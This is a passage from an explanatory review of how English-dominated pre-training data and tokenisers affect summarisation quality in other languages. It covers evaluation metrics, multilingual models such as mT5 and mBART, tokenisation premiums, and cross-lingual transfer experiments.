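# English-centric pre-training and the quality of automatic summaries in other languages

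## How summarisation models are pre-trained, and in which languages

Automatic summarisation shortens a text while keeping its main content. Since about 2019, the strongest summarisers have been language models. These neural networks learn the patterns of written language from very large collections of text, then write a summary one word, or part of a word, at a time. Most of the text in those collections is English. The resulting models write good summaries in English but tend to write worse ones in other languages, especially those with little text online.

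Three conditions, which people often confuse, can cause a gap in summary quality between languages. A model may have learned from only one language, from a language other than the reader's, or from too little text in the reader's language. An English-only model meets all three conditions for a Bengali reader, while a Portuguese-only model meets just the first for a Portuguese reader, and there is no obvious reason why that alone should make its summaries worse. Identifying which condition is causing a gap requires knowing how these models learn, what text they learn from, and how researchers score the results.

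### Two kinds of summary, and how to score them

An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summariser writes new ones. Copying is simpler but often loses coherence, as Rafi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS*. New sentences read better but are harder to keep accurate. A copied sentence is already in the right language even if the model knows little of that language, but an abstractive model has to supply the grammar and vocabulary itself.

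Researchers usually score a summary with ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences it shares with a human-written reference summary of the same article. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each version gives a recall (the shared count divided by the count in the reference), a precision (the shared count divided by the count in the summary) and an F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

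The reference "The council closed the old bridge on Monday" has eight words, and the summary "On Monday the city shut the bridge" has seven. They share five words: "on", "Monday", "bridge" and two instances of "the". ROUGE-1 recall is therefore 5/8, precision is 5/7 and F1 is 0.67. The reference has seven pairs of adjacent words and the summary has six, but they share only "on Monday", so ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.15. The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing for gaps, is "the … the … bridge". It has three words, so ROUGE-L F1 is 0.40. Papers usually multiply these figures by 100.

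That summary is fair, but ROUGE doesn't count "shut" as a match for "closed". In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) concede that ROUGE penalises abstractive summaries too heavily and does not measure linguistic quality. It has further faults outside English. BERTScore compares meanings instead. A pre-trained language model turns every word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context, and each word is then paired with the most similar word in the other text. The average similarity over the reference's words gives recall, the average over the summary's words gives precision, and F1 combines the two as before.

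### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

Training a summariser from scratch would take a great many articles with human-written summaries, which are expensive. Developers therefore start with pre-training, a long first stage in which the model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. They hide part of a text and train the model to restore it, or train it to predict the next word, so nobody has to write the answers. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), what the model learns this way ranges from spelling to the fact that a tuba won't fit in most backpacks. Raw text is plentiful, at least in some languages. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, yields about 20 terabytes of it a month.

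Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, here pairs of an article and its summary. Prompting skips that step. The user gives the model the article with an instruction, and the model writes the summary as a continuation. An early attempt added "TL;DR" to news stories and had the language model GPT-2 continue the text. According to Zhang and colleagues, it reached a ROUGE-2 of 8.27 on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of English news, compared with 21.47 for their own fine-tuned model. Prompting works far better now, partly because developers follow pre-training with post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes these two stages as the standard recipe. Either way, the model draws on what it learned in pre-training, and so depends on the languages of the pre-training text.

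### PEGASUS: writing back the missing sentences

Researchers at Google and Imperial College London designed PEGASUS solely for summarisation. They hypothesised that the closer the pre-training task is to summarising, the less the model has to learn afterwards. Since no large stock of summaries exists, they made substitutes out of ordinary documents.

Suppose the document is a news item of four sentences. A program compares each sentence with the other three and computes a ROUGE-1 F1, as though the rest of the document were the reference:

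| Sentence | Words shared with the rest | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The library on Mill Street will close in June. | 7 | 0.38 |
| The council says the building needs a new roof. | 3 | 0.16 |
| Readers can return books to the library until June. | 3 | 0.16 |
| A smaller library will open on Park Street in autumn. | 6 | 0.32 |

The first sentence scores highest, so the program treats it as the most important and replaces it with a placeholder. The model receives the three remaining sentences and has to write the missing one. It can't just copy from them, because neither "Mill" nor "close" appears there. It has to infer a closure from a bad roof, a deadline for returns and a replacement branch. It can't infer "Mill", but over millions of documents such unguessable details have little effect on what it learns. In a longer document, the program removes several sentences and joins them into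 one pseudo-summary.

Zhang and colleagues also tried removing random sentences, or the first ones. Choosing sentences by importance worked best across four test collections. Removing the first sentences worked fairly well on news, where the opening usually sums up the story, and much worse on how-to instructions and forum posts.

The PEGASUS paper's clearest evidence for pre-training comes from comparing two copies of the same network, one pre-trained and one not. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, pre-training raised ROUGE-2 from 10.8 to 16.6. The gain depended heavily on how many labelled pairs were available for fine-tuning. It was under one point with four million examples of headline writing, but with 42,000 forum posts the score tripled, from 1.9 to 6.1. A larger PEGASUS model beat the previous best results on six of twelve collections after fine-tuning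 on just 1,000 examples each. Crowd workers rated its XSum summaries at that level of training 3.4 out of 5, against 3.2 for the human-written ones. Pre-training therefore helps most where labelled pairs are scarce, which puts languages that also lack raw text for pre-training at a disadvantage.

The pre-training method is not specific to English, since counting shared words works in any language that a program can split into words. The focus on English came from the training text. One version of PEGASUS was trained on C4, a collection of 350 million web pages selected to be in English, and another on HugeNews, a collection of 1.5 billion articles from news and news-like sites. Zhang and colleagues describe the types of site in HugeNews, from major publishers to high-school newspapers, but not its languages. They tested PEGASUS only on English collections.

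The choice of pre-training corpus affected scores even within English. The HugeNews version did better on news, and the C4 version did better on instructions and forum posts. A mismatch in language would plausibly affect scores more than a mismatch between news and forum posts, but this is only a guess until someone tests it.

### BART and T5

PEGASUS, BART and T5 are all pre-trained by damaging a text X to get g(X), then adjusting the model to make the original as probable as possible given the damaged version, which means maximising log P(X | g(X)). The three differ in how the text is damaged and in how much of it the model has to write back.

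In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained Facebook's BART model to restore damaged documents. They removed runs of tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes), three long on average, until 30% of the text was gone. They put a single placeholder in each gap, so the model also had to work out how many tokens were missing. Then they shuffled the sentences, and the model had to write out the entire original document in order. Summarising is a natural next step, since it also involves reading a text and writing a rearranged version of its content. The training corpus was 160 gigabytes of English news, books, stories and web text.

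Google pre-trained T5 by hiding 15% of the tokens, again in runs of about three, and training the model to generate only the missing text. T5's main novelty is that every task takes text as input and produces text as output, with a short prefix naming the task, so a single model can summarise, translate and classify.

Raffel and colleagues built C4 to pre-train T5, using Common Crawl pages from April 2019. They kept only pages that a language detector judged to be English with a probability of at least 99%, because most of their test tasks were in English. They also kept only lines that ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. This second rule alone would have removed much Bengali and Hindi text, because sentences in those languages traditionally end in a vertical stroke. The filtered corpus was about 750 gigabytes.

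### mBART and mT5

By 2020 researchers had two remedies for the English bias. They could repeat the same pre-training in another single language, or deliberately pre-train one multilingual model on many languages at once. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, count dozens of single-language models, including a T5 for Brazilian Portuguese.

mBART is BART's recipe applied to 25 languages. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Denoising Pre-training for Neural Machine Translation*, kept the cut-out runs and the shuffled sentences, and added a symbol that tells the model which language to write. They took the text from Common Crawl, and the amounts were wildly unequal: 300.8 gigabytes of English, 66.6 of German, 1.6 of Burmese. A later version, mBART-50, doubles the number of languages, as *Multilingual Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Denoising Adapters* (2021)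 records. The original purpose was translation, but the network can be fine-tuned on summaries just as BART can.

mT5 keeps T5's objective and covers 101 languages. Its corpus, mC4, draws on 71 monthly crawls where C4 used one, because some languages are so rare online that a single month yields almost nothing. Xue and colleagues also had to drop the punctuation rule. They replaced it with a filter on line length.

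Developers of a multilingual model have to balance how often each language appears in training. The model starts to memorise a small language's few texts if they come up too often, but learns English badly if English comes up too rarely. The mT5 team drew each language in proportion to its number of pages raised to the power 0.3. In mC4, English has roughly 60,000 times as many pages as Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. After the adjustment, English supplied 5.67% of the training examples and Yoruba 0.20%, a ratio of about 28. Increasing the exponent to 0.7, which stays closer to the natural proportions, raised accuracy on a test of logical inference by 1.3 points in Russian but lowered it by 4.8 in Swahili.

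This rebalancing changes how often the model is trained on each language but adds no new text. mT5 was trained on about a trillion tokens in all, so Yoruba's 0.20% share amounts to some 2 billion tokens, but mC4 holds only 0.05 billion tokens of Yoruba. The same Yoruba pages must therefore have been repeated about forty times, while only roughly 2% of the available English was used. A multilingual model can thus remove the first condition, learning from one language only, and leave the third, too little text in the right language, almost unchanged.

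### The language mix of large language models

The large language models that people now prompt for summaries learn by predicting the next token in corpora far bigger than C4. The early corpora were mostly English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) collects developers' figures, which show that the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was 92.65% English, followed by French at 1.82%, with Bengali below 0.01%. The data for Google's PaLM (2022) was 22% non-English. *Getting More from Less* (2024) reproduces Meta's table for Llama 2 (2023), which lists 89.70% of the data as English and 8.38% as unidentified, including some program code. German was the next largest language, at 0.17%.

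Llama 3, released in 2024, was pre-trained on a mix of about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual tokens. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) take the last figure to mean that 8% of the tokens were non-English. The other 92% was not all English prose, since it included the code. Meta chose the 8% by experiment, weighing scores on English tests against scores on multilingual ones, so the low share reflects Meta's priorities as well as what the web contains.

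Percentages can understate the growth in non-English training text, though, because the totals have also grown. Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. If Llama 2's percentages hold for tokens, it had some 35 billion tokens of identifiable non-English text, while Llama 3 had about 1.2 trillion, more than thirty times as much. Most of such an increase can be in just a few languages. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts Llama 3.2, a later model in the same series, at 8% multilingual data out of 9 trillion tokens, or about 100 billion tokens for each of the seven languages it supports. SmolLM3, an open model released in 2025, had 12% out of 11 trillion.

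Few developers publish the language composition of their training data, and the practice is not becoming more common. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families, up to August 2026, against a fixed list of disclosure requirements. Thirty-seven releases adequately stated the size of their training data, but only two met the requirement on language composition, for which a partial breakdown does not count. Llama 2 met it, but the later Llama 3.1 did not. All 14 fully open releases also failed it, although anyone can inspect their data.

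Outsiders can estimate the mix of languages in a model's training data from the text it generates. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) generated 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens from each model without a prompt, then ran a language detector over the output. They assumed that the proportions of languages in this output match those in the training data. The table compares their estimates with the developers' figures and a sample of Common Crawl.

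| Model or corpus | English | Largest other language | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% | Sample of pages |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 92.7% | French, 1.8% | Developers' figures |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.7% | German, 0.2% | Developers' figures |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% | Estimate from output |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | 77.7% | Chinese, 16.2% | Estimate from output |
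| Gemma 3 (2025) | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% | Estimate from output |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% | Estimate from output |

For Llama 2, whose actual language proportions are public, the method put the languages in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 means identical order. These correlations are little evidence that the estimated percentages themselves are accurate. As a rough check on the percentages, Llama 3.1's output was 7.7% non-English, close to the 8% that Meta reported. The estimates also come from the smaller models in each family, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

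Taken at face value, these figures show the English share falling to about three quarters by 2025, still far above the 43% found on the web. Much of the share that English lost went to Chinese. In Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, English and Chinese together make up 96% of the output, while Russian, the second most common language in Common Crawl, makes up 0.6%.

### Low-resource does not mean little spoken

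A low-resource language is one with little digital text or few labelled examples, however many people speak it. For example, Bengali has more than 200 million speakers and Danish has about six million, yet the mC4 corpus holds 7.3 billion tokens of Bengali and 29 billion of Danish. Per speaker, that is over a hundred times as much Danish. Estonian, with around a million speakers, has nearly as much text in the corpus as Bengali. mBART's 25 languages include Estonian and Latvian but not Bengali. Token counts may also overstate the amount of Bengali content, since models often need more tokens to write the same content in Bengali than in English. The ratio between the two token counts is known as the tokenisation premium.

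Hindi and Swahili are in a similar position to Bengali. In MADLAD-400, a web corpus that spans more than 400 languages, each has less than 0.3% as many tokens as English, according to Longpre and colleagues. The amount of text a web corpus contains in a language depends on how much people publish online in that language and how much of it passes the filters.

The definition covers a lack of labelled pairs and a lack of pre-training text, and the second is more serious. PEGASUS could work with 1,000 labelled examples because it was pre-trained on 1.5 billion articles, whereas mC4 has only about 50,000 pages in Yoruba.

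## Measurements of tokenisers: how many more tokens other languages need

Before a model processes an article, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary, typically of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens, from a sample of text before pre-training starts. If most of the sample is English, the vocabulary will contain many whole English words but only fragments of words in other languages.

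### How a tokeniser learns its vocabulary

The usual method is byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the sample, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate the process with the phrase "she shakes shoes". A dot stands for a space here:

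| Pair merged | Text after the merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | s h e · s h a k e s · s h o e s | 16 |
| s + h | sh e · sh a k e s · sh o e s | 13 |
| · + sh | sh e ·sh a k e s ·sh o e s | 11 |
| e + s | sh e ·sh a k es ·sh o es | 9 |

The tokeniser later applies the same merges, in the same order, to any text it receives. Merging "s" and "h" shortens a lot of English text but doesn't shorten Bengali text, which uses neither letter. In a mostly English sample, the most frequent pair is English in nearly every round, so the vocabulary fills up before it includes many Bengali pairs.

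Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. An English letter takes one byte and a Bengali letter takes three. Unless the tokeniser merges those three bytes, a single Bengali letter can become three tokens, while a common English word is one.

### The tokenisation premium and fertility

For the same content and the same tokeniser, the tokenisation premium is:

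premium = tokens in the other language / tokens in English

Fertility can be computed without a translation:

fertility = tokens / words

Fertility, the number of tokens per word, is a poor way to compare languages because some languages express far more in a word than others. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokeniser split that word into nine tokens and the six-word English sentence into six, fertility would be nine times as high in Inuktitut as in English, but the premium, the ratio of tokens needed for the same content, would be only 1.5.

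*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) traces this line of research to two papers from 2023. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues) found that some languages needed up to about fifteen times as many tokens as others for the same content. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues) showed across 22 languages that commercial models, which charge by the token, therefore cost more to use in some languages than in others.

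Several audits in 2026 repeated the measurement on newer tokenisers. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 pieces of Python tutoring material into five languages. Churchill and Skiena used 997 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Somide also used FLORES sentences, but calculated the premium as a ratio of fertilities. All four tested the tokeniser that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 and kept for GPT-5:

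| Audit | Text | Bengali | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Python tutoring | 1.56 | 2.37 | – |
| Churchill and Skiena | FLORES | 1.72 | – | 5.91 |
| Câmara | Declaration of Human Rights | 1.69 | 3.14 | 6.76 |
| Somide (ratio of fertilities) | FLORES | – | 1.85 | 7.36 |

The Bengali figures agree well. Roy and colleagues report the lowest, probably because their translations keep code and error names in English. When they counted only items written mostly in Bengali script, the premium for the longer passages rose from 1.50 to 1.79.

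The Yoruba figures vary much more. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but with tone accents and dots under some letters, which Roy and colleagues suspect the vocabulary covers poorly. Their Yoruba text was also machine-translated, and they checked it only for obvious errors, so 2.37 is a rough figure. For Amharic, Somide's figure is a quarter higher than Churchill and Skiena's on sentences from the same collection. The most likely reason is that Amharic uses fewer words than English for the same content, which inflates a ratio of fertilities.

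The highest premium in these audits is 19.09, for Shan, a language of Myanmar, under the old tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Shan's premium is 8.10, and Bengali's has dropped from 9.70 to 1.72. Between Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, the vocabulary grew from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and the training text became far more multilingual. Somide found that the average premium for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24 between these two versions.

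Current tokenisers still differ widely. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared translations of English news and found that Khmer needed 2.43 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 3, but 14.32 times as many with Tekken, from the French company Mistral. Even French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many tokens as English.

A low premium can mean that a tokeniser is failing to represent the text. Churchill and Skiena measured Chinese at 0.29 under T5's tokeniser, which would make Chinese over three times as compact as English. They counted only ten three-byte characters in the vocabulary. Nearly all Chinese characters take three bytes, so this count casts doubt on their presumption that the vocabulary includes many of them. Câmara describes a more likely cause, unknown-token collapse, in which a tokeniser replaces whole stretches of an unfamiliar script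 with a single "unknown" token. T5's modest premium of 1.39 for Bengali probably has the same explanation. If so, the original T5 can't summarise a Bengali article at all, because it receives little more than unknown tokens.

### What the premium costs a summariser

Every model has a limit on how many tokens it can take in. For GPT-2 the limit is 1,024, so an English article of 900 tokens fits. The Yoruba version of that article, at a premium of 2.37, needs about 2,130 tokens, so a model with the same limit takes in only the first 48%. The Bengali version, at a premium of 1.56, needs about 1,400 tokens, and the model takes in the first 73%.

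Those two premiums come from a much newer tokeniser than GPT-2's. With its own tokeniser, GPT-2 would need about 8,700 tokens for the Bengali article and would read only 12% of it. A summary of just the opening may be passable for a news story, but it would be much worse for a court judgment with the ruling on its last page.

Recent models have much larger context windows. GPT-4o's holds 128,000 tokens, and Roy and colleagues divide this by the token premium to get an effective window of about 82,000 for Bengali. That is many times the length of a news article, so truncation can't explain why a current model summarises a Bengali article badly. Truncation can still affect summaries of very long documents or large batches of articles.

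The premium also makes summaries more expensive and slower to generate, because the model produces them one token at a time. At a premium of 1.56, a billion tokens of Bengali pre-training text hold only as much content as about 640 million tokens of English.

### Causes of the premium, and repairs

To test how much the language of the sample matters, Serval trained tokenisers on equal amounts of European Parliament proceedings and varied only the share of French. The French premium was about 1.82 with no French in the sample and 1.17 with a quarter French. Increasing the share to three quarters reduced French token counts by only another 2.3% and raised English ones by 3.8%. A modest amount of French therefore removed most of the premium in this experiment. Bengali might need a larger share because, unlike French, it can't reuse pieces of English words.

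Treating languages equally doesn't fully remove the premium. Arnett, Chang and colleagues trained about 7,000 single-language tokenisers for 97 languages, using the same amount of text and the same range of vocabulary sizes for each language. The languages still needed widely different numbers of tokens for the same FLORES sentences, partly because tokenisers normally can't merge across a space, so a language written with many short words uses more tokens. Allowing such merges reduced both the token counts and the differences between languages. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language also reduced the variance in token counts, by about 85%.

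Using raw bytes instead of merged tokens does not eliminate the disparity, because writing systems also differ in how many bytes they need for the same text. Shan needs 3.94 times as many as English.

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed the rule for choosing merges. In each round, their program finds the language that the tokeniser currently compresses worst, then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text. They tested a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens on 30 languages and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. The coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, and average compression stayed the same. The method needs a small set of translated sentences to compare the languages, and developers must adopt it before they pre-train the model.

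Churchill and Skiena tried giving already trained models new tokens for characters missing from their vocabulary. Each new token's vector is the average of the vectors the model already uses for the pieces of that character. They ran sentences through a small Llama model with and without the new tokens, then compared the model's final internal representations. On a scale where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction, traditional Chinese scored 0.98 but Bengali only 0.72. They didn't test whether the model still wrote well, and 0.72 is low enough that its Bengali could have become much worse.

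A tokeniser with a vocabulary specialised for some languages needs more tokens for others. Serval's French-English tokeniser used 11.5% fewer tokens than Tekken on French but 30% to 38% more on Spanish and German. Câmara, who founded a company that develops language models, found that a vocabulary built for Portuguese lowered the token premiums of Guarani and Quechua by about 24% compared with the best general tokeniser, but couldn't represent Bengali or Amharic properly.

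### Whether a high premium makes summaries worse

A high premium means that text in a language costs more to process and that less of it fits in models with short input limits. It could also make the language harder to learn, since the model has to assemble words from fragments that mean little on their own. But languages with high premiums also tend to have little training text, which alone could make their summaries worse.

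Studies disagree on whether models are less accurate in languages that need more tokens. Somide compared premiums with GPT-4o's accuracy on tests of knowledge, inference and mathematics in 15 African languages, and found a correlation of 0.039, which is practically zero. Amharic had a much higher premium than Wolof (7.36 against 1.52) but also higher accuracy (59% against 37%). Somide infers that developers can switch to a cheaper tokeniser without worrying about quality, but 15 languages are too few to support that conclusion, as the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. Serval reports that *The Token Tax* (Lundin and colleagues, 2026) found that higher fertility did predict lower accuracy in 16 African languages.

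Foroutan and colleagues provide better evidence, because they changed the tokeniser and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained models of 3 billion parameters with ordinary byte-pair encoding and with hybrid versions of their method, which choose half the merges in the ordinary way. They tested the models in 22 languages. With the main hybrid version, accuracy rose in 14 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the standard error. Making token counts more equal had no clear effect on quality.

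This test wasn't very sensitive. In Bengali, all the models scored between 23% and 25%, no better than guessing (25%), so we can't tell from those scores whether the tokeniser had any effect. The benchmarks also didn't include summarisation.

Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, approached the question through grammar. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish build long words from strings of separate suffixes. Fusional languages pack several grammatical meanings into one ending. Arnett and Bergen compared 1,989 small single-language models, trained on matched numbers of tokens, and found that those for agglutinative languages had higher perplexity, meaning that they predicted text less well. They tested three explanations:

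- **Badly placed cuts.** If tokenisers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places, fewer cuts should fall between stem and suffix. In a test of 22 languages, the tokenisers found that boundary more often in agglutinative languages (66% of the time) than in fusional ones (53%).
- **Too many tokens.** Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same text, but token counts did not correlate with perplexity.
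- **Too little text.** Arnett and Bergen turned to another set of models, whose developers had given more bytes of training text to languages that need more bytes for the same content. The gap between the two groups shrank and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077).

They conclude that the gap comes from differences in the amount of training text, when that amount is measured properly, and that no language is harder for a model because of its grammar.

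Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, agree that token counts explain the gap poorly but dispute the other conclusions. The second set of models also differed from the first in its tokenisers, vocabulary size and languages, so any of these could have narrowed the gap. A p-value of 0.077 doesn't show that the gap is gone. They also object to comparing perplexities across languages, because two equally good English translations of one Spanish sentence can get different perplexities.

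These objections are sound, but they don't settle what role grammar plays. Poelman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may come from how many different tokens can plausibly follow each one. By their measure, this number is over three times as high in Finnish as in English. To isolate the effect of the amount of training text, they propose training pairs of models with the same language, tokeniser and design but different amounts of text.

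## Controlled pre-training experiments: how far training in one language helps another

Researchers test how text in one language affects what a model learns about another by pre-training many models that differ only in their mix of languages. They then compare the models' accuracy on tests or their loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Adding a second language can lower the loss in the first, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. It can also raise the loss, an effect called interference, because the model has to use the same parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns, for both languages.

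### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, pre-trained models of the same size on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. They called this decline the curse of multilinguality and attributed it to limited capacity, since a fixed number of parameters was shared among more languages.

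Widening the network allowed the 30-language model to match the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged. All the models had vocabularies of 150,000 tokens, so the 100-language model also had fewer tokens for each language. These experiments therefore can't fully separate the effects of too few parameters from those of too small a vocabulary.

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, avoided this problem by giving each target language a fixed tokeniser. They trained the single-language models that Arnett and Bergen later reused in their work on grammar, as well as 8,454 multilingual models, each on one target language and ten others. Chang and colleagues expressed every result as the number of target-language tokens that a single-language model of the same size would need to predict that language equally well.

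For languages with only a million tokens of training text, adding text in similar languages helped as much as having up to 33% more text in the target language, and adding text in dissimilar languages helped as much as having up to 22% more. The best results came from adding 100 million tokens in other languages, which helped only as much as roughly 330,000 more tokens in the target language.

When a language already had a billion tokens of training text, adding a billion tokens in other languages made models worse at that language. It hurt the largest models about as much as deleting 63% of the target-language text, and the smallest about as much as deleting 88%. The largest models had only 45 million parameters, far fewer than the models people now prompt for summaries. Since the harm shrank as models grew, 63% is probably much too high for a current model.

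### ATLAS: transfer between pairs of languages

Longpre and colleagues extended these experiments to models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their study, ATLAS, includes 774 training runs on MADLAD-400 and tests in 48 languages.

To measure whether a source language s helps a target language t, they trained one model on t alone and another on an even mix of s and t. The single-language model read d_mono = 42 billion tokens. They then counted the tokens, d_bi, that the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss in t:

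score(s → t) = −(d_bi − 2 × d_mono) / d_mono = 2 − d_bi / d_mono

A score of zero means the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens. Half of those were in t, so it trained on as much t as the single-language model did, and the text in s neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 would mean it needed only 42 billion tokens in total, so a token of s helped it learn t as much as a token of t did. At −0.5, it needed 105 billion tokens, 52.5 billion of them in t, so the text in s slowed its learning of t.

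The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the bilingual models needed about 12% more target-language text when the scripts matched and about 20% more when they differed. Sharing a language family also improved the scores. Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian, helped each other.

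English was among the five best source languages for 19 of 30 targets, ahead of French (16) and Spanish (13). But when the average score is negative, a top-five place may only mean that English does less harm than most languages. Transfer is also often one-sided. Across all language pairs, the score in one direction had almost no correlation with the score in the other (−0.11).

The full matrix has 1,444 scores (38 × 38 languages), but Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 or 90 of them directly (the paper gives both numbers). These came from ten languages, including Hindi but not Bengali or any African language. To estimate the others, they continued training a multilingual model on one language at a time and recorded how its loss changed in the rest. A statistical model then converted those changes into transfer scores. It explained 85% of the variance on measured pairs not used to fit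 it. The scores for the languages with the least text therefore depend on a conversion learned from languages with much more.

Training text from outside a language family seems to affect the loss for that family. Earlier work had treated transfer between distant languages as negligible, and *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, proposed that a family's loss depends only on that family's share of the training mix. ATLAS counts text in other languages separately, and its formula predicted results for unseen mixes better, with an R² of 0.82 against 0.70 for the earlier formula.

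### ATLAS: the cost of adding languages

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on evenly balanced mixes of 4 to 50 languages, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(K, N, D) = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the language being tested. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The formula has three parts:

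- **L∞** is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- **A × K^φ / N^α** is the loss from limited model size. It shrinks as parameters are added and grows with the number of languages, since φ is 0.11.
- **B × K^ψ / D^β** is the loss from limited text. It shrinks as text in the language is added. Because ψ is −0.04, it also shrinks slightly as other languages join.

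Quadrupling the number of languages raises the size term by about 16% (a factor of 4^0.11), which is the curse of multilinguality, and lowers the text term by about 5% (a factor of 4^−0.04), which is cross-lingual transfer.

The way to quadruple the number of languages that takes the least computation, without raising the loss in any of them, is to use 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text. Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, spread evenly over 10 languages. A 40-language version would need 2.8 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens. Each language would supply 6.85 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, or 32% less. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it would rise by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8. Training four separate 10-language models would take 4 times the original computation, slightly more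 than training one 40-language model.

This calculation assumes that 6.85 billion distinct tokens are available for every language. MADLAD-400 has only about 770 million distinct tokens of Swahili, so the model would have to be trained on all of them about nine times. The formula doesn't account for text becoming less useful as it is repeated.

ATLAS also shows that training on a single language is not in itself a handicap. Single-language models needed less computation than multilingual ones to reach the same loss, and the difference was clearest in English. If a single-language summariser is poor, the more likely causes are training on the wrong language or on too little text.

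### Training from scratch or adapting a multilingual model

A developer who wants a model for one language can train it from scratch or continue training an existing multilingual model on that language. Longpre and colleagues compared these options for models with 2 billion parameters. Their multilingual model had already been trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages, so it started ahead. The models trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. In a later summary, Longpre and colleagues caution that the exact number of tokens needed depends on the multilingual model and its training mix. This number also rises with model size.

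Few languages have that much text. The table shows how many times a model would have to read all of a language's text in MADLAD-400 to reach even the lower threshold:

| Language | Distinct tokens | Readings needed for 144 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | Less than 1 |
| Russian | 705 billion | Less than 1 |
| French | 363 billion | Less than 1 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 1.2 |
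| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 18 |
| Swahili | 0.77 billion | 187 |

For Hindi and Swahili, adapting a multilingual model is clearly better unless someone finds far more text. The experiment did not test whether an English-only model would be as good a starting point.

### Disputes over the curse

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, dispute that adding languages is harmful in itself. They trained models on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of other languages, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. They kept the languages in their natural proportions in one set of runs and boosted the smaller languages in another, much as mT5's developers did.

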